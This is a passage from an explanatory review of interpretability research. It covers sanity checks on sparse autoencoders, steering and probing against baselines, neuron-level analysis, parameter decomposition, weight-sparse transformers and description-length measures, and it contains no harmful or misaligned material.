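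A fairer test would include near misses, such as texts about poodles. Without them, a rise in scores as latents become rarer may be due more to the test than to the latents.

### SAEs with random parts

If a high score shows that an SAE has learned something about the model, an SAE that could not learn should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this in two ways.

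The first test used synthetic data with 3,200 known features, which had random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at once. Four kinds of SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent.

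An SAE could explain this much variance with the wrong directions because any 20 directions chosen at random cover about 20 per cent of the variance in a 100-dimensional space, and an SAE can pick the best 20 of 3,200 for each input. The test was also demanding because the data had 100 neurons, while the compressed-sensing formula k log(m/k) gives about 101 as the number needed, before any constant factor.

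In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. This fits Peng and colleagues' prediction that SAEs find common features first, but it also shows that an SAE can miss many of the rare features even when its dictionary has room for all of them.

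The tests on real activations compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second had a random encoder, so chance determined what each latent responded to, apart from its threshold. In the third, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

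| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the best single latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing swaps some latent values between two subjects, for example to make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in but still output French as the language Parisians speak. The fourth metric, the explanation score, averaged 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values.

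Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can score well on these metrics without having found meaningful features, and they stress that they are criticizing the metrics, not judging SAEs. The conclusion is correct, but the handicapped SAEs were less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room to learn. This SAE's encoder was also unconstrained, and explanation scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder alone determines. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

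The random decoder also had an advantage, because the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly at random instead, the variance explained fell to 0.43.

Some of the gaps are larger than they look, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5: it would fail completely at changing the target but preserve everything else. Measured from 0.5, the random decoder kept only a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the editing test there could hardly distinguish any SAE from no edit. Across three random seeds, trained SAEs were significantly better than the handicapped ones in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

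### SAEs trained on random networks

Another check randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of these models that had random weights and so could not have learned any concepts.

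Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped across layers, but in the smallest model the random versions scored noticeably worse. In a control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's vector every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The readable latents in the random networks seem to come from individual words. A random network still gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that vector, and the word itself is an accurate label. Heap and colleagues checked whether latents responded to one token or to many. In the trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers, while those in the random models stayed token-specific. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference, because a correct label such as "the word tennis"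 scores as high as a correct label for an abstract idea.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, show that single-token latents are easy to label. In GPT-2 small, the published explanation contained the latent's top token for 64 per cent of single-token latents and 8 per cent of the others. The first layer contained 91 per cent of the single-token latents.

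### Structure in the data or in the model

These results support the broader objection that SAEs may find sparse structure in text rather than the model's units. This could happen because multiplying an activation by a matrix W, even a random one, preserves the sparsity of its code. If the activation is Dz, where z is a sparse code, the result is WDz, which has new directions WD but the same code z.

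Random networks may also create apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed data built from sparse features, and separately Gaussian noise, through small random networks. Before the data passed through a network, SAEs could describe the sparse inputs with much sparser codes than the noise. Afterward, the difference nearly vanished. An accurate sparse reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for the descriptive claim, since a few random operations can make data with no sparse features look sparse.

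A latent that reflects a property of the text may also reflect something the model uses, because a model that predicts text well has to represent what the text is about. Cho and colleagues tested this in trained models using single-token latents, the ones most likely to mirror the data. The models relied on these latents, since deleting them significantly lowered the model's score for the corresponding token in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE.

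Other evidence shows that SAEs can detect the effects of training. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights than in the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are rare to begin with, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

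Readable latents therefore do not, by themselves, show that the model learned the corresponding units. It is still unclear how many of a trained model's latents reflect something beyond the data. To find out, researchers would need to compare latents in the trained and random versions of the same network, or change the latents and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

### Probing with few or poor examples

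Suppose a company wants to detect messages that ask for medical advice. It could train a probe on the model's activations or on the latents of an SAE. The latents are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain more information. They could still help when labelled examples are scarce, because choosing among a few relevant latents requires less learning than finding a direction in thousands of dimensions.

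*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with ordinary probes on more than 100 classification tasks. The researchers chose conditions in which they expected latents to help: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual tasks, but choosing from both kinds of probe did not consistently beat choosing from ordinary probes alone. SAEs also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

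This failure is more serious than a low explanation score because, if the model's concepts are sparse and the SAE has found them, its latents should be a good starting point for learning a concept from a few examples.

### Steering against simple baselines

Steering means changing a model's activations to change what it writes, for example by setting the latent for a concept to a high value. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the existing labels of SAE latents. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

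Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, worked best for steering the model's output, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive. They also did poorly at detecting concepts, in a test that included near misses such as a related word used in another sense. One of the best and simplest detection methods was to average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't.

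The comparison may have been unfair to the SAEs' directions. The simple method learned from 144 examples of each concept, while the SAE depended on an automatic label. If a latent labelled "baseball" responds to sports scores instead, using it to steer the model toward baseball fails even if the latent matches a real feature of the model.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had given their own questions. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. After removing latents with little effect on the model's output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each. One successful example used a latent labelled "alcohol". When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the steered model answered correctly and then advised drinking responsibly.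 The response scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, with an overall score of 1.5.

On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B this way scored about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had scored in AxBench. It still scored lower than prompting, and the method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B. The LoRA scores came from different concepts, and the new concepts seem to have been easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. But latents with automatic labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found, so much of the earlier failure probably came from labels and selection rather than the directions themselves. The method also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

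### Whether readable SAEs steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the SAEs by explanation score and by steering score and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher explanation score also had the higher steering score in about 65 per cent of pairs.

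The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It fell to 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each level had only 15 SAEs, so only the 0.54 correlation clearly differs from zero.

Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that were good at steering. They measured how much increasing each latent changed the model's confidence in its next word, and kept those with large changes in either direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 out of a possible 2. Some of this gain may come from trying several groups of latents for each SAE and keeping the best-scoring group. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering and readability fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

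The study shows that a high average explanation score is a poor reason to choose an SAE for steering. This is unsurprising, because an explanation describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, whereas steering adds the decoder's direction to the activation. The study compared whole SAEs, so it does not show that a readable latent steers worse than an unreadable one in the same SAE.

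### Which failures concern sparsity

A poor result for an SAE could come from the sparsity assumption, the SAE's training, or the way researchers label and score its latents. The steering results provide little evidence about the sparsity assumption. Comparing average activations with and without a concept requires the concept to have a direction, but it doesn't depend on how many other concepts are present. We would expect this method to succeed if models had sparse features and SAEs recovered or labelled them badly.

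The failures on synthetic data also suggest that training is at fault, because those features were sparse by design and a TopK SAE could find them when they were equally common. Cho and colleagues also suspect the training recipe, based on a comparison of published SAEs. After they deleted a single-token latent from one family of SAEs, the token almost always recovered close to its previous rank, but in two other families the damage lasted. The activation function did not explain the difference.

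Two findings bear on sparsity more directly. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with a much higher L0 steered about as well as very sparse ones, so strong sparsity does not seem necessary for steering. Wang and colleagues found a stronger correlation between readability and steering among their sparsest SAEs, but that does not mean that sparse SAEs steer better overall. The second finding, the probing result of Kantamneni and colleagues, counts against sparsity as a useful prior for learning known concepts. It isn't decisive, because a sparse dictionary with the wrong directions would fail in the same way. A cleaner test would compare sparse and dense dictionaries that used the same training data, number of units and labelling method.

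### Discovering unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the good and bad results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In probing and steering, the concept is already known, and researchers can use labelled examples to fit a direction to it. An SAE learns its directions without being given the concept, so it starts at a disadvantage. It should have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, such as when a researcher wants to find out what distinguishes popular headlines from unpopular ones.

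SAEs lost the comparison in AxBench, but their latents had supplied the list of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues likewise first noticed the character-counting curve through the latents of a sparse dictionary, then described it better by other means. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, switching to another method costs little. By Wu and colleagues' figures, generating 144 labelled examples costs less than one cent.

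How well the defence works depends on what the researcher wants to discover. Someone studying what makes headlines popular needs latents that people can understand and that predict popularity on new headlines. Those latents can reflect the text more than the model, so the results from random networks don't count against using them. Someone who wants to know what a model has learned, perhaps to find a hidden bias, needs latents that reflect the model. A readable latent then only suggests a hypothesis, which the researcher has to test by changing the model's activations.

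The features an SAE misses also limit its use for discovery. In the synthetic test with unequal frequencies, most SAEs missed over 90 per cent of the features, and they did worst on the rare features. An unknown concept that matters for safety may well be rare, so failing to find it in an SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The defence that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts also needs to be tested against baselines. Clustering the activations, or asking a language model to read two sets of texts and list the differences, can suggest unknown concepts too. The poor results of SAEs on tasks with known concepts do not show that they are better than these methods at discovery, which only a comparison on the same data could establish.

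## Sparsity in neurons and weights instead of a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, so its readable latents may come from the text or the autoencoder's own training instead of the model. Some researchers avoid this problem by looking for sparsity in the model's own neurons and weights.

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that computes thousands of hidden numbers from a token's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. In the research below, a neuron is one of the MLP's hidden units. When active, it adds its value h times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. A neuron and its vector therefore resemble an SAE latent and its decoder direction, except that the model learned both during its own training.

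### Cammarata's case against superposition

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neuron in that model's last layer made sense either. Superposition seemed to explain both observations. Nick Cammarata, who helped find these examples and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation.

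His main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that researchers have since made to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had one for each kind. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to pack unrelated concepts together, since the smallest versions should then have been the least readable.

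This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the confusion in InceptionV1's last layer, though the conclusion depends on what counts as easy to interpret. The change from one car neuron to several also resembles feature splitting. In an SAE, splitting is evidence against the recovery claim because the latents change while the model stays the same. Here the model changes, so the coarse neurons could be the right units for the small network and the fine ones for the large network.

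Cammarata also rejects the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the signal from that combination. He now reports that nothing uses the combination, and he knows of no other published example.

He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call its meanings unrelated. An SAE could give each meaning its own latent, which would make the labels simpler but hide the connection.

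Even readable neurons may be an incomplete set of units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found the curve detectors that fill gaps between InceptionV1's neurons and could split some of its polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, the most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and that people in a user study found the principal components easier to understand. Principal components are typically dense, so this result also counts against the idea that readable units must be sparse. However, AlexNet might have faults like those Cammarata found in InceptionV1.

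### Estimates for language models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14 for readability. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, count the positive and negative values of a neuron separately, and he calls each a pole. In contrast to the 2023 results, preliminary audits suggest that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

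Cammarata warns that these figures depend on which activations are included and how meanings are counted. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, so including weak activations adds related meanings. Some of its activations seemed unrelated only because the labelling tool used the preceding text and not the next word, which was "boat". Similar idioms in two languages could be counted as one meaning or two. In small samples of strong activations, he estimated that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but he advises against treating any such score as precise.

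The estimates concern readability, not sparsity, since dense units can be readable too.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's numbers, since researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them produce an answer.

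### How many neurons a token needs

Three weeks later, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of these experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

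The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and this experiment left it untouched. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8 per cent), but about 18 per cent of all active neurons once the shared expert is counted. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 per cent was enough to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise. Leaving out the shared expert therefore made the model look sparser than it is, but not by enough to overturn the finding.

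The same post extends the test to 23 open models, with less favourable results. In the table, each model keeps just enough neurons to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

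Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, that share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

A share of 21.5 per cent is barely sparse. If 21.5 per cent of neurons are necessary for each token, the average neuron is necessary for 21.5 per cent of tokens, about twice Sun and colleagues' threshold for calling an SAE latent dense. Across the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, the share averages about 4,600 neurons per layer. That is about twenty times the 200 to 250 latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommended for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, though the models and tests differ. The true number of necessary neurons may be lower, because the test keeps the strongest activations, and a strong activation need not have a large effect.

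Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because the router has already filtered the tokens each expert receives. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The check did not include Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

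### What a written description predicts

Tigges and colleagues also asked whether short descriptions could capture what neurons do. They traced which earlier parts of the model activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these roles. Most neurons had only one role or one dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each.

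A judge model given a description of the neuron could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether it would be active in a passage. The passages were compared with random text, which contains few near misses, so this test is easy in the same way as the tests of SAE latents.

In a harder test, the judge had to simulate the neuron's value at each token. Setting a neuron to zero raises the model's loss, and using the simulated values instead reverses part of that increase. The simulations reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable increase, which does not mean that 73 per cent of the simulated values were right. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of this was recoverable, a score of 73 per cent would mean that the simulated values lowered the loss by 0.058.

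This test covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to values above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which gives them a reason for the restriction, but the descriptions may explain little about the values in between. The score also measures only how well simulating a single neuron makes up for removing it. If researchers replaced every neuron with a simulation, the errors could add up across layers.

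Descriptions may also fail on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of texts is crucial, because people want interpretability to predict behaviour in situations nobody has seen. He or she proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Tigges and colleagues did go beyond existing text in one respect, since their judge used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

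A neuron's output can be simpler than the list of things that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention "John". In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that adds only one concept at a time can still have two functions, because a negative activation adds its output vector w in reverse, and −w may promote something quite different from w.

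Researchers can read SAE latents by their outputs too. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated which words each latent's direction makes more likely. On average, about a quarter of the latents for two Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent group of words. That share partly reflects the three cutoffs, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of a reference layer, so no more than half of that layer's latents could pass. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, deleting a latent that passed changed the score of its main word more than deleting a comparable latent that failed. Reading outputs is therefore an improvement in method that works for latents as well as neurons.

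One clear practical advantage of neurons over SAEs is that they need no training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples, and these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though better than keyword search.

### Superposition between layers

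Evidence about neurons does not settle whether the residual stream uses superposition. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all of which read from and write to a residual stream of 5,376 numbers, so their directions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream uses superposition but the neurons do not, because the residual stream needs it more and superposition in both places would create too much interference.

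If Linsefors is right, the neuron results are most damaging to SAEs trained on MLP neurons, such as the one Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. SAEs trained on the residual stream still address a real problem, because the residual stream's coordinates have no special role. In most designs, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights around it, and the model would behave in almost the same way. Rotating the neurons' axes, however, would change what the network computes, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function to its own input.

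Superposition between layers also makes the connections harder to interpret. If one unit writes the tennis direction from earlier, (1, 0), and a later unit reads the Korean text direction, (−0.5, 0.87), the strength of the connection between them is the dot product, −0.5. If tennis and Korean text never occur together, this connection has no effect and is only a by-product of the limited space, but someone reading the weights might conclude that tennis suppresses Korean.

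In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use the term "interference weights" for connections between features that do nothing useful or cause harm. They argue that even a perfect set of features would have such weights between them. They also say that neurons are polysemantic, contributing to different features in different contexts, which Cammarata disputes. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose two ends were never active together across millions of tokens. A model with sparse activity can therefore have dense connections, most of them idle on any one input.

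### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components so that each input needs only a sparse set of them. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).

The network that squeezes tennis, Korean text and DNA sequences into two dimensions gives a small example. Its weight matrix has one column for each feature:

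| | Tennis | Korean | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second output | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

An input with only tennis is the list (1, 0, 0), which multiplies the second and third columns by zero. We could delete those columns without changing the output. If each column is a component, this input needs only one of the three.

The method's components must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple, which roughly means that it reads from and writes to few directions. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole matrix could count as a single component. Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input, then trained the components so that the ones that mattered reproduced the network's output on their own. The method recovered one component per feature on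 toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues.

That version was expensive and sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey restricted every component to reading one direction and writing one. A small network predicts each component's importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies the component by

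m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays whole, while one with g = 0 shrinks by a random amount. The model's output has to stay the same anyway, so the method can call a component unimportant only if removing any part of it does no harm. A penalty on the total importance keeps the number of needed components small.

Since the components must add up to the model's weights, they cannot leave out part of the model as an SAE's reconstruction does. But the sparsity penalty can still select the wrong components. Suppose an input has separate entries for dog and labrador, so a labrador is (1, 1) and any other dog is (1, 0). The matrix maps the dog entry to the vector p and the labrador entry to q. Here are two ways to split the matrix into components.

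| Components | Needed for a labrador | Needed for another dog |
|---|---|---|
| Read dog, write p; read labrador, write q | Both | First |
| Read dog minus labrador, write p; read labrador, write p + q | Second | First |

In the second split, the first component is 1 − 1 = 0 on a labrador, so it is not needed. Both splits add up to the same matrix. If half of all dogs are labradors, the second split uses an average of one component per dog and the first uses 1.5, so the second has a lower penalty. This is absorption again, in the weights instead of the activations. The reduction depends on the dog and labrador values being equal, so it disappears if they vary independently.

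Results from parameter decomposition have also been used as evidence in the dispute over superposition. Linsefors points out that VPD, a later method from Goodfire, found fewer active components in a model's MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs had packed many extra computations into their neurons, one would expect more components than neurons. The low count suggests that they did not, but a method that merges components or misses rare ones would also produce a low count.

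### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can also train a model to be sparse instead of searching for sparsity in an ordinary one. Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. They also limited activity mildly, allowing about one unit in four to be active.

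They trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. Among models that predicted text about equally well, the circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. A person can follow every step. SAE latents alone don't allow this, because a list of active latents doesn't show how one leads to another.

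Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

These models strongly support the readability claim for sparse connections, but they are not evidence for the descriptive claim about ordinary models, because the researchers imposed the sparsity. To study an existing model this way, the team trained maps between its activations and those of a sparse model, which again raises the question of whether a learned translation is faithful.

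### Sparsity without a separate dictionary

The approaches differ in what they expect to be sparse and in where the sparsity comes from.

| Approach | What is sparse | Source of the sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Latents active on a token | A penalty or limit on a second network |
| Neuron analysis | Neurons with a strong effect on a token | The model's ordinary training, plus a cutoff |
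| Parameter decomposition | Weight components needed on an input | A penalty on how the weights are split |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Connections between units | A limit on the model during training |

Sparse activity doesn't require sparse connections. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can run on a small share of its neurons even though training did not force most of its weights to zero.

The neuron results support a mild form of the descriptive claim but weaken the argument for SAEs. If a few hundred neurons in an MLP layer account for most of its effect, and people can interpret them, then the MLP is already fairly sparse in its own neurons. Training a dictionary on those neurons then adds reconstruction error, absorption and dependence on the dictionary's size to solve a problem that may be much smaller than researchers thought in 2023. Finding neurons doesn't require a sparsity prior, though choosing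 which ones to interpret does require a cutoff.

Neurons also provide a dictionary for the residual stream. In most transformers, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector, the outputs of the attention layers and every neuron's contribution hw. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so later layers may use these vectors much as earlier ones do. This sum is exact, whereas an SAE's reconstruction is approximate, but the sum has far more terms. To find out what one token's activation contains, a reader might have to look through hundreds of thousands of neurons instead of a few hundred latents.

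## Description length and natural language as alternatives to sparsity

A list of a few hundred latents is shorter than a list of hundreds of thousands of neurons, but counting entries ignores the size of the dictionary the latents come from. Identifying one latent out of a million takes more information than identifying one out of a thousand, so *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring a description in bits.

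### Counting bits instead of latents

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have an SAE's decoder. The sender transmits the code for each activation, and the receiver rebuilds the activation from it. Among equally accurate SAEs, the best is the one whose codes take the fewest bits. This is the minimum description length principle, which statisticians have long used to choose between models.

If the dictionary has N latents, each active latent needs about log₂ N bits to identify it and B bits for its value, so a code takes at most about

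L0 × (B + log₂ N) bits.

Here are three SAEs with the same reconstruction error and 7 bits per value.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents | Bits per active latent | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 7 + 10 | 170 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 7 + 14 | 168 |
| 1,048,576 | 7 | 7 + 20 | 189 |

The last SAE has the sparsest code but needs the most bits.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active latent, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, which does not follow from their formula. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93 per cent of the variance and the other two codes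 are lossless. The comparison also leaves out the bits for the dictionary itself, which Fel and colleagues included in their count for blocks.

Description length is closely related to the priors behind sparsity penalties. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an event of probability p, so the term −log p(z) in the sparse coding objective is already a code length. The usual penalty assumes that all latents are equally rare, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues measure how often each latent takes each value. Under their method, encoding whether a latent is active takes one bit per input if it is active on half of them. The simple formula would assign the same latent an average of 7.3 bits in the GPT-2 SAE, so the more exact count penalizes dense features much less.

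Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same error. The latents of the sparsest SAEs looked like whole digits copied from the data, and those of the densest looked like small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but the images are simple and the researchers judged the strokes by eye.

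### How far bits limit splitting

Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent to the description length. In the GPT-2 SAE, this adds 65 bits per token, so doubling shortens the description only if the number of active latents falls from 65 to 62 or fewer. Feature splitting must therefore stop eventually, but the required reduction is small enough that splitting could continue well past the model's own features.

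Counting bits also limits the use of latents for combinations of features. Suppose two features each appear in 10 per cent of inputs, and an SAE can add a third latent for inputs that have both. The table counts only the bits needed to specify which latents are active.

| Inputs with both features | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent features) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

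The third latent lowers the average L0 in both cases, but it saves bits only when the two features appear together in more than about 2.5 per cent of inputs, well above the 1 per cent expected by chance. Description length therefore removes the incentive to combine unrelated features, but it still favours combining features that often appear together, even if the model represents them separately.

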